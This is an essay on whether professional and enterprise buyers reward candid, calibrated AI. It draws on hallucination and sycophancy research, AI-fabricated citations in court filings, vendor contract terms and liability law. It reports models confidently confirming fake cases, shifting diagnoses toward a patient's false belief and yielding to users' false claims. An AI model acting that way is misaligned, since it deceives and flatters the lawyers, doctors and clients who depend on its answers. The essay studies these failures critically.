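# Do enterprises and professionals create a market for candid, reliable AI?

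## Why would professionals pay for AI that admits doubt and disagrees?

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from huge collections of text and use them to answer questions. Most people know them through chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Companies buy access to the same models, either directly or inside specialist products for legal research, clinical notes, financial analysis and programming. Anthropic counted more than 300,000 enterprise customers by late 2025, according to *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025). An enterprise buyer is the organization that chooses and pays for a tool, and the person who uses the tool may not be the one who chose it.

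Professionals face consequences for their mistakes that someone asking for a recipe does not. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing risks a court sanction, and a bank that misjudges a loan bears the loss. So it seems they should be willing to pay for AI that states its doubts and tells them when they are wrong, and that companies that want their business should build it.

Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that AI that admits doubt can be worth its extra cost where wrong answers are expensive, as in chip design or medical diagnosis. Such a model needs more computing because it has to evaluate several possible responses to estimate its certainty before answering. Consumers want quick, confident replies, and the article predicts that they would abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. The evidence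 for that prediction is thin. It comes from an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings.

AI companies make this argument too. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told a Stanford audience that most of the company's revenue comes from businesses, that businesses are risk averse, and that none of them wishes Claude would make more things up (McDowell, 2026). Her brother Dario, the chief executive, told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability", and that consumer companies tend to end up selling advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. Both are describing their own customers, whom they have good reason to flatter. They also both talk about reliability, but neither mentions customers who pay for disagreement.

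### Reliability and candor

Reliability is how often a system's answers are correct on the tasks people give it. A tool that gets 95 of 100 tax questions right is 95% reliable on those questions. A system is candid when it says what it has reason to believe, including when it has doubts or disagrees with the user. For example, a candid tool asked by a law firm partner to tidy up a clause might reply that the clause is probably unenforceable. Anthropic has turned much of this into a test, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, of whether the model pushes back, holds its position under challenge, praises ideas only as far as they deserve it, and speaks frankly regardless of what the person wants to hear.

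A hallucination is output that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. The cause is partly statistical. A model can't work out a birthday from other facts about a person, so a date that appears only once in the training text is very hard to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the researchers predict that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training can teach it to say "I don't know".

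Abstention means declining to answer when confidence is too low. The right reply to the birthday question, for example, would have been "I don't know." Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated tool marks 100 answers as 90% certain, about 90 of them will be right. Abstention is only as reliable as the model's calibration. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a confident response can be wrong, and that a wrong response is not always a random guess, because models also repeat familiar human misconceptions. A model will not abstain when it has high confidence in a misconception.

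Sycophancy means shifting an answer toward what the user already believes or wants to hear. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) describes a test in which a model plays the clinician and ranks possible diagnoses after every turn. In one case, the model initially ranked the correct diagnosis first, but within one turn it moved "Vorliera syndrome", a nonexistent disease that the patient believed in, to the top.

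*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user signals a belief or preference, the answer moves toward it, and independent judgment suffers as a result. Agreement alone doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does warmth or a change of mind because of new evidence. A true answer can still be sycophantic if the model would have agreed with the user either way.

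A tool can be reliable without being candid. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual recall across fields such as law, health and business. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced it, explains that most benchmarks reward a guess over an admission of ignorance, so this one subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, with 79% of answers correct. Its net score of 67 implies that, in every 100 questions, it answered about 12 wrongly and declined or only partly answered about nine. So when Fable 5.2 did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. That rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a small model, so declining evidently does not depend on size. The questions are hard by design,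 and error rates in daily work should be lower.

*DLawBench* (2026) tests models in simulated legal consultations, where a client tells a story that the court record may not support. Some models took in the client's account thoroughly but failed to correct the disputed parts, then used real legal knowledge to build a case on it. *DLawBench* calls the result "professionally packaged error". A supervising lawyer who checked the law in such a memo might well find it sound, because the error is in the facts.

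Giving a model the right answer makes it less likely to give in to a user's false claim, but does not always prevent it. In the medical tests in *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), users pressed false claims on models, and only some of the models had the verified answer in their instructions. Leaving that answer out multiplied the odds of giving in by 2.3 in longer conversations and by 4.9 in single exchanges. In one category of question, models that had the answer still gave in 13.7% of the time.

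### The argument in six premises

The case for a market in candid AI needs several things to be true at once.

1. Errors are costly.
2. The cost falls on the buyer.
3. The buyer can tell better tools from worse ones.
4. The buyer pays for candor, and not only for accuracy or speed.
5. What vendors build for this buyer reaches everyone else.
6. The demand extends from checkable facts to open-ended judgment, meaning advice on questions with no agreed answer key and late or no feedback.

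The first four premises would be enough to give professionals candid tools. The last two are needed to extend the benefit to the public, and to questions of strategy or ethics whose answers nobody can mark right or wrong.

How much harm an error does depends on whether anyone notices it in time. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) identifies the main problem as false answers that sound convincing, such as plausible citations and mostly correct summaries. As the tools improve, people may stop checking their output and miss the remaining errors.

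Convincing errors also make it hard for buyers to compare tools, because they don't show up in a demonstration. Sycophancy is especially hard to compare. *Why LLMs Give In* found that it varied more between medical questions than between models. In longer conversations, the odds of sycophancy were about 16 times as high for an especially prone question as for an average one, while for an especially prone model they were 5.6 times as high as for an average model. A single score for a whole product would hide most of the variation between questions.

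Whether buyers pay for candor is the least certain of the first four. Kahn reported that most enterprises would pay more for even a slight edge in accuracy on essential tasks, but added that this could change as the gap between models narrows. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's Americas business, said customers ask, "Does the model do what you asked it to do? Yes or no?" These customers want reliability and obedience, so a tool that objects to a request might not satisfy them.

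Consumers may also push vendors toward more agreeable AI. After users complained in August 2025 that a new version of ChatGPT was less agreeable, OpenAI representatives promised a warmer one, according to Computer Weekly's *How can enterprise AI be made less sycophantic?*. A vendor could sell candid AI to hospitals and a more agreeable version to everyone else.

Some participants in online discussions of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, are optimistic about the sixth premise. They argue that organizations already have an incentive to train models for wisdom, roughly good judgment on hard questions, so wiser advisors would take little or no extra effort to develop. They also warn of fake wisdom, where a model invents support for whatever its user already hoped was true.

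### When an answer is worth giving

Simple arithmetic shows why doubt should have a price. Suppose a right answer is worth V to the buyer, a wrong one costs L, and "I don't know" is worth nothing either way. If the tool's answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth, on average,

pV − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero only when pV is larger than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (V + L).

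If a right answer saves a law firm $100 of someone's time and a wrong one costs $3,000 to put right, the firm gains from an answer only when it is more than about 97% likely to be right (3,000 / 3,100). On average, an answer that is 90% likely to be right saves $90 and costs $300, so the firm would be $210 better off with "I don't know". Someone settling a pub argument, who gains about as much from a right answer as they lose from a wrong one, should take any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong.

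When a wrong answer carries no penalty, the threshold falls to zero and a model always does best by guessing. Developers have mostly tested their models under that rule. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that admits uncertainty and one that always guesses. The one that guesses scores higher on nearly every leaderboard, so developers who train for leaderboards will tend to produce models that guess.

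They propose that the test's instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn none, and a mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points. This is the law firm's rule with V set to 1. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, while the firm's prices imply a penalty of 30. At those prices, the most accurate model on the Artificial Analysis test would lose the firm money if its answers went unchecked, since 79 right answers would earn $7,900 and 12 wrong ones would cost $36,000.

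Kalai and colleagues would ideally set the penalty to match real harm, but they call this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the application and the user. A hospital or a bank knows which tasks it will use the AI for and has some record of the harm its past mistakes have caused, so it could set a threshold and hold a vendor to it. This is probably the best reason to expect enterprise buyers to reward AI for admitting doubt when public leaderboards have not.

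### What a calibrated warning is worth

Most professionals can check an answer, which is better than simply accepting or rejecting it. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, of which 90 are each 99.5% likely to be right and ten are each 60% likely to be right. A check costs $30 and an uncaught error costs $3,000. With no checks, the firm should expect 0.45 errors among the 90 reliable answers and four among the ten doubtful ones.

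| What the firm does | Cost of checks | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | $0 | $13,350 | $13,350 |
| Checks all 100 answers | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Checks only the ten doubtful answers | $300 | $1,350 | $1,650 |

A firm can choose the option in the last row only if its tool marks the ten doubtful answers. Without the marks, every answer looks about 95.6% likely to be right, so it makes sense to check them all. The marks save $1,350 per 100 answers, even though they don't make the tool more accurate. To match that saving without marks, a tool would have to be right 99.45% of the time.

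The example assumes that the warnings are accurate, that someone acts on them, that a check catches every error, and that the firm itself bears the $3,000 loss from each missed error. If only 97% of the 90 unmarked answers were right, they would contain 2.7 errors and the total cost would rise to $8,400, far more than the cost of checking everything. If a check cost $10, the firm would do better to ignore the marks and check all 100 answers for $1,000. With these numbers, a warning helps to direct checks only when a check costs between $15 and $1,200.

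Disagreement can be priced in the same way. Suppose lawyers at the firm run 1,000 of their own conclusions past the tool, and 50 are wrong. A tool that agrees with everything leaves $150,000 of errors in place, however good its legal knowledge. Checking all 1,000 conclusions by hand would cost $30,000. If a tool objects to 45 of the wrong conclusions and 55 of the sound ones, the lawyers spend $3,000 on 100 checks and miss five errors worth $15,000. The total of $18,000 makes this the cheapest of the three options, even though more than half of the tool's objections are mistaken.

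## What have AI errors cost the professionals who relied on them?

The law firm in the worked example lost $3,000 whenever it missed an error. The best public evidence of what real errors cost comes from the courts, because lawyers file their work publicly and the other side has a strong reason to look for mistakes in it. If a cited case does not exist, the judge often explains in writing what should happen to the lawyer who cited it.

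### The court record

*AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content made up by AI, usually citations to nonexistent cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started it in April 2025. It held 712 decisions by late December, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The total reached 2,184 on 10 October 2026. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reported a total of 2,334 by 23 November.

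Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted the US entries that involve a lawyer. It found four from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The number of new cases worldwide has started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Some of it probably reflects cases not yet found, since he keeps finding older decisions. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 entries date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions are older.

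Many entries in the database record no punishment, only a warning or an order to explain. Charlotin also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed, a choice he calls a judgment call. Most of the people in the database are not professionals. Of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill counted, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers.

Nobody can work out an error rate from these numbers without knowing how many filings used AI and how many contained errors that nobody noticed. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented US cases with the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, and arrives at one in 41,000. Clio sells software to law firms, and its figure is bound to be too low as a measure of AI error, because the 40 million include every case in which nobody used AI and the 955 leave out every undetected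 fake. Charlotin has developed a citation checker, so he would have more to gain from sounding alarmed, but he told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

The sums are mostly modest. Of the 587 US lawyer entries, 158 list a dollar figure, with a median of $3,000, and 69 of those are for $5,000 or more. These figures combine fines with orders to pay the other side's legal fees. The other 429 entries, nearly three-quarters, list no payment. An earlier analysis, Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), found that about 28% of incidents led to warnings and 19% to fines.

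Courts have also imposed non-financial penalties. Charlotin records a Florida case from January 2026 with a $7,000 costs order and a requirement to speak to bar associations or law students about the experience. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a judge in another case fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on AI in legal practice, but still granted part of his request.

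### From a $5,000 fine to a suspension

The first well-known fine came in June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyers had a research subscription that covered few federal cases, so they used ChatGPT. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers defended them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

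One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. If it had answered "I can't confirm that," he might have looked the case up. This is the clearest example in the court record of where a candid answer might have changed the outcome.

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, which began as a family dispute over an Oregon winery, is the most expensive US case in the database. Lawyers for one side filed three briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and included fabricated quotations from real ones. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* breaks the $110,204.38 total into a $15,500 fine and $94,704.38 for the opponents' legal fees. The judge set the fine at $500 for each of the 15 cases and $1,000 for each of eight quotations.

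A local lawyer who had lent his name to the case, but had not written or signed the briefs, owed 15% of those fees, or $14,205.66. The judge permanently dismissed the clients' claims, so no court has ruled on whether they were right, and the clients have appealed. He also found that one of the clients had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. The lead lawyer, who had taken the case for free, had still not paid the fine in June 2026. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reported that the judge called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume". The next largest sum in the US entries is $85,567.75. In Canada, a $31,150 costs order from June 2026 is the highest so far, according to an expert cited in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

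A lawyer can also lose the right to practice in a court. The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) is a disciplinary order against two California immigration lawyers. Their opening brief cited two cases that did not exist, and the government's lawyers did not mention this in their reply. Both sides then asked the judges to decide the case without a hearing. The judges refused, and one of the lawyers found the fake cases while preparing to argue.

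His colleague told the court that the faulty citations were typographical errors, and offered two real cases that did not support the argument either. At the hearing, the lawyer who appeared said several times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that the person who drafted the brief, a law graduate without a license, might have. No licensed lawyer had read the cases cited. The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practicing before it for six months, though their clients won the case.

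The firm had banned AI, so it had not chosen a tool for its staff based on reliability. Better products do little for a firm that has decided not to buy any, especially when its staff use AI anyway.

Five days after that order, a federal judge in Mississippi went further in a fee dispute between a lawyer and a city. Both sides had cited cases that AI invented. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from the district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe.

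Large firms have been embarrassed too. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in New York, apologized for AI errors in its work, even though it had AI policies. A $3,000 fine would be trivial for such a firm. The damage is to its reputation for careful work, which is much of what its clients pay for. There is no public figure for how much business the firm lost.

### What courts charge for a cover-up

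Several judges have tied the penalty to how candid the lawyer was after the mistake came out. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had taken responsibility and been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit said its sanctions, including the suspension, were severe because of a "repeated failure of candor". In the winery case, the lead lawyer deleted the fake cases from the briefs but left in the legal claims they were supposed to support, which the judge called an attempted coverup.

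Other lawyers have avoided formal sanctions by taking responsibility for AI errors. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* describes a trademark case in which the judge imposed none after a lawyer accepted responsibility and the firm promised to train its staff. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in a Delaware case fined two lawyers $3,000 but spared a third, who took responsibility for the errors even though he or she had received the filing at the last minute.

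In late 2025 an Oregon appeals court set a tariff of fines: $500 per false citation and $1,000 per false quotation or misstatement of the law. Law & Crime quotes the tariff, and the judge in the winery case later borrowed it. In March 2026 the Oregon court applied it to a brief with at least 15 fake citations and nine fake quotations, which came to $16,500. The court capped the fine at $10,000, partly because the lawyer had explained the errors in detail and changed how the office worked. Another reason was that the lawyer had responded before the tariff existed, so not all of the $6,500 reduction was for candor.

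All of this rewards lawyers for candor, but it does not automatically create demand for candid tools. It may even weaken that demand a little, because if lawyers who confess promptly can expect a warning, they have less to lose from a tool's errors than the headline fines suggest. But the Ninth Circuit now expects lawyers to tell the court where an error came from as soon as they learn of it. A firm can do that only if it knows which passages AI wrote, so it has some reason to want tools that record this.

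### Refunds, and the gaps in the record

In the best-known case outside the courts, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed in 2025 to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Deloitte had used AI in preparing the report, which cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Later that year, similar false citations turned up in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador for about C$1.6 million. Deloitte stood by the plan's recommendations.

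These cases are more relevant to the argument about markets than the court fines are. In Australia, a customer got back part of what it had paid for faulty work, with no judge involved. But the firm was embarrassed because outsiders looked up its references, which any reader with time could do. A report with sound references and bad advice would have been much harder to challenge.

Medicine, finance and engineering have no comparable public record, although an error in any of them can do far more damage than a fake citation. Hospitals usually investigate wrong diagnoses in private, and banks have no reason to publish the loans they misjudged. If someone sues, a confidential settlement may hide both the sum and the part that AI played. In law, malpractice payouts and lost clients may also go unreported. Documented losses from AI errors are therefore scarce in the professions that people cite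 most often to argue that experts will pay for reliability. The losses aren't necessarily small, but in these professions the first premise, that errors are costly, rests on what people know about errors in general.

The harm documented in the legal record also extends well beyond the lawyers who made the mistakes. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, points out that clients depend on these lawyers in matters as serious as criminal charges and the loss of parental rights, that opposing lawyers waste hours looking for cases that don't exist, and that courts have to police these filings. Unless a judge orders the lawyer who chose the tool to pay the other side's fees, most of this harm falls on other people.

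### Is the penalty larger than the time saved?

The judge in the winery case thought a fixed fine might not deter anyone. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living", he wrote, and a lawyer might decide that $500 per fake case is a fair price for having a chatbot do the research. He therefore added the other side's fees to the fine.

The calculation he had in mind is easy to sketch, though most of the inputs are guesses. Suppose that a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and that checking the citations in a brief takes two hours, so a check costs $600. Suppose also that 5% of unchecked briefs contain a fake and that someone notices half of the time. A lawyer who skips the check then has a 2.5% chance of getting caught. If getting caught costs the median $3,000, the expected loss is

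0.05 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $75,

which is 15 minutes of the lawyer's time. Judged on fines alone, skipping the check comes out $525 ahead.

Whether a $600 check pays for itself depends mostly on the chance of getting caught, which nobody knows. The immigration case suggests it may be well below 100%, since the government's lawyers did not flag the fakes, which came to light only because the judges insisted on a hearing. The table shows how high the chance would have to be for the check to pay for itself, at different costs of getting caught.

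| Cost to a lawyer who gets caught | Chance of getting caught at which the check breaks even |
|---|---|
| $3,000 (the median US payment) | 20% |
| $15,500 (the fine in the winery case) | 3.9% |
| $110,204 (everything the lawyers owed in that case) | 0.5% |
| $250,000 (losing a valuable client, say) | 0.2% |

The last row is the obvious objection to this calculation, because fines are the smallest part of what a lawyer stands to lose. Charlotin told AFP that the lawyer's credibility ends up "in tatters", even though some still win their cases on the merits. Anyone who searches for the lawyer's name may find the judge's opinion for years afterwards.

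The expected loss from skipping a check is much higher when it includes damage to the lawyer's career. About a fifth of the US lawyer entries in the database, 116 of 587, record a professional sanction. Many of these are milder than a suspension, but if each cost the lawyer $100,000 in lost work, the average cost of getting caught would rise by about $20,000. The expected loss from skipping a check would then be around $570, still slightly less than the check costs. If one in 20 of the lawyers who got caught also lost a client worth $250,000, the expected loss would be about $880, and checking would clearly be worth it.

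The reply is probably right for a lawyer with a reputation to protect and clients who read the news. It is weaker for someone with many small cases and no time, who may never see most clients again. The fines are well documented, but the answer depends on lost clients, for which there is little evidence.

The risk of sanctions has not stopped lawyers from using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If sanctions are changing behavior, they are changing how people use these tools and perhaps which ones they choose.

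### What the penalties encourage people to buy

A lawyer who takes the threat seriously can check more or buy a better tool. The courts want lawyers to check more. The Ninth Circuit told lawyers to read everything they cite, whether or not AI drafted it, and explained that the violation happens when a lawyer signs and files the brief. This applies even if the lawyer uses a more reliable product, and other courts have sanctioned lawyers who used AI tools made for the legal profession.

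That rule removes much of the value that calibrated warnings had in the law firm example. The firm saved $1,350 per 100 answers by checking only the ten doubtful ones, but a lawyer has to read every case cited in a court filing, where the penalties apply. The warnings might still save time earlier, by showing which lines of research to drop before they reach a draft, and they keep their full value in internal work that no court will see.

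The penalties also fall mainly on the kind of error that is easiest to spot and fix. Anyone can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist, and software can do the same before the user sees the answer. Charlotin told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue". If the fall in cases continues, vendors may well remove nearly all of the fake citations without making their tools more likely to express doubt or disagree with a lawyer.

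Errors that a simple search won't catch may already be replacing invented cases. The Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). The Ninth Circuit suspects that misreadings of real cases will do more harm in the long run than invented cases, because finding misreadings takes close reading and some are hard to tell apart from poor legal reasoning.

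In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, errors in a brief revised with AI remained even after the other side pointed them out. The lawyer had filed the brief without verifying its citations, and it contained false quotations from real cases. When the other side objected, he filed a correction the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). A tool that only checked whether each case existed would have passed both versions. The lawyer chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use it. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

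## Who pays when the AI is wrong, the professional or the vendor?

The lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* paid for his own errors. Judges have also held lawyers responsible when the AI came from one of the best-known suppliers in the legal market.

### A brief drafted with a trusted tool

The clearest example is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). John Farris had pleaded guilty and was challenging a finding that he had a leadership role in drug trafficking, which counted against him at sentencing. His lawyer, Steven Howe, was working at public expense and had no disciplinary record in a 40-year career. In August 2025, Howe's office acquired CoCounsel, the AI platform of the legal research service Westlaw. A staff member uploaded documents from the trial court, CoCounsel produced a first draft, and Howe worked on it for six hours. He repeated the process for the reply brief.

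The judges became suspicious when they saw the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, although the sources were real. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a finding like Farris's in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. In another case the defendant had won, but on a counting question unrelated to Farris, and he had conceded that he directed others. Anyone who read the two opinions would have caught the misstatements.

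When the judges demanded an explanation, Howe admitted that he had not checked the draft properly and accepted full responsibility. They thanked him for his candor but removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

Howe had said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel. The judges answered that lawyers should not use technology without knowing how it can go wrong, "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". They also faulted him for leaving a staff member to supervise the AI's work. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, was not a party to the case and paid nothing.

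### The duty to check

In civil cases in federal trial courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. If the other side objects, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing before that side can ask the court for sanctions. This grace period does not apply when the judge raises the problem. The lawyer's firm normally shares responsibility for a violation, so the organization that bought the tool may also have to pay.

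In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association, the largest association of US lawyers, said that how much a lawyer must check generative AI output depends on the tool and the task. Output from a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has enough experience with the tool to rely on its results. That gives lawyers a financial reason to prefer a reliable tool, because checking its output takes less time. The reason is weaker for court filings, where lawyers have to check every citation anyway.

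Doctors are in much the same position. A patient who sues for malpractice has to show that the doctor provided worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have, and following a software recommendation is not a defense in itself. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, said in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for how they use AI.

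This standard can discourage doctors from listening to a tool that disagrees with them. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out in 2019 that a doctor who follows standard care is usually safe from liability, even if the AI correctly recommended something else. A doctor who departs from standard care on the AI's advice risks liability if the patient is harmed. So the legally safest use of the tool is to confirm what the doctor already planned to do, which is a poor basis for a market in candid AI.

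### What the contracts promise

A professional who pays for an error might hope to recover the money from the vendor. The standard contracts leave little room for that.

In its US general terms, Thomson Reuters (2023) warranted that its services would broadly match their documentation. If they did not, the customer's only remedy was repair or replacement. The company did not promise that the services would be free of inaccuracies, excluded liability for damage that inaccuracies caused, and made the customer "solely responsible" for the accuracy of any output. It also refused to pay penalties imposed by any governmental authority, which probably include court fines. The company was still using these terms in May 2026.

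For claims not covered by those exclusions, the terms generally capped the company's liability at 12 months of fees. A lawyer paying, say, $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, about 2% of what the lawyers in the winery case owed.

Thomson Reuters promised to defend customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property, such as copyright. In return, customers had to indemnify the company, which meant covering its legal costs and damages, without a cap, if anyone who benefited from the service through them made a claim against it. If a client harmed by a bad brief had sued Thomson Reuters, the lawyer might have had to pay those costs and damages.

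Thomson Reuters' *AI Usage Policy* (2026) forbids customers from using the company's AI to help them give professional advice unless a qualified professional reviews the output first. Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026) contain no warranty of accuracy and make that policy part of the contract. A lawyer who skips this review therefore breaches the contract with the vendor as well as the duty to the court.

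Makers of general models offer similar terms. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business contract made the customer solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of output. It capped most liability at 12 months of payments but left OpenAI's indemnity for intellectual property claims uncapped. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found that the January 2026 version still included the cap and the indemnity.

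OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add rules for particular professions. Users of ChatGPT for Healthcare should always verify its information and not rely "primarily or solely" on it when making decisions about a patient. Another clause states that OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Users of the financial product remain responsible for their decisions, and people who use Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, are responsible for what the agents do on their behalf.

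Vendors of clinical tools also leave the decision and the risk with the professional. AgileMD, which sells software to hospitals, has warned in its terms that its output may be incorrect and disclaimed all liability for losses arising from it. EBSCO addresses its terms of use for DynaMed and related products, including Dyna AI, to clinicians "who will rely on their own discretion and judgment".

Many specialist vendors build on someone else's model, which makes a guarantee harder to offer. Anthropic tells schools that nobody should rely on factual claims in its output without checking them independently. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts in which vendors pass almost the same warning on to their customers. A vendor that guaranteed accuracy would have to pay for the model's mistakes and could not expect to recover the money from the model's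 maker.

Software vendors used disclaimers like these long before AI, so the disclaimers don't prove that vendors distrust their own products. A large bank or hospital group may privately negotiate better terms, but a solo lawyer like Howe is unlikely to. A court may also refuse to enforce a disclaimer.

### Who will guarantee an answer?

A few companies accept the cost of errors on narrow tasks. Digital Diagnostics sells an AI system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, without needing a doctor to interpret them. The company has said that it takes responsibility for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. The system gives no diagnosis if the quality of the photographs is too poor.

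Intuit, the maker of the tax program TurboTax, has long guaranteed that it will pay any tax penalty and interest that result from a calculation error. Intuit can offer this because a calculation is either right or wrong, and the program does the same arithmetic for everyone. A guarantee for a legal memo would be much harder to write, since lawyers could disagree about whether the memo contained an error.

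Insurers can also take on the risk. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018, which lets a vendor promise a level of accuracy and pass on the cost of missing it. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London insurance market for losses from AI that performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses each model before insuring it, and the policy can pay out if accuracy later falls well below the assessed level, so a model that was mediocre from the start would not trigger a payment by staying that way.

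Other insurers have been moving away from covering AI risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies including those that cover professional mistakes. Each insurer decides whether to use such exclusions, so two law firms with the same AI tool may have very different coverage. Lawyers' malpractice policies also commonly exclude fines and sanctions, whether or not AI was involved.

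Insurers worry about AI partly because its errors can be correlated. One lawyer's misreading of a case harms one client, but if a popular model misreads it, thousands of firms may make the same mistake in the same week. An insurer then can't count on premiums from customers without claims to cover the claims of the others.

Insurance could still help buyers who cannot judge a tool for themselves. An insurer that has to pay for errors has a reason to test the product, and buyers could learn something about the result from the premium. This works only if the insurer has good data on errors and charges more for worse tools, rather than adding a flat surcharge for every firm that uses AI.

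### Could the law move the cost to vendors?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even without proof that they were careless. According to the European Parliament, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so courts have yet to rule under it. Product Law Perspective (2026) advises companies that they cannot use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to injured people.

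The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI that customers use over the internet, as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. But the directive is meant to compensate people, not companies, and it excludes most of what a professional firm stands to lose. The table assumes that defective software caused the loss.

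| Loss | Does the directive provide compensation? |
|---|---|
| Injury to a patient, including medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| Income the patient loses because of the injury | Yes |
| Someone's private files, if restoring them costs money | Yes |
| Files that people use for work, even if they also use them privately | No |
| Equipment that people use only for work | No |
| A law firm's fine, wasted hours or lost client | No |

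The last row covers pure economic loss, which is money lost without any injury or damage to property. It does not trigger liability under the directive, although a firm may still sue under a contract or other national law. The directive could therefore give makers of clinical AI a strong new reason to avoid errors that injure patients, but it gives makers of legal and financial AI a much weaker one.

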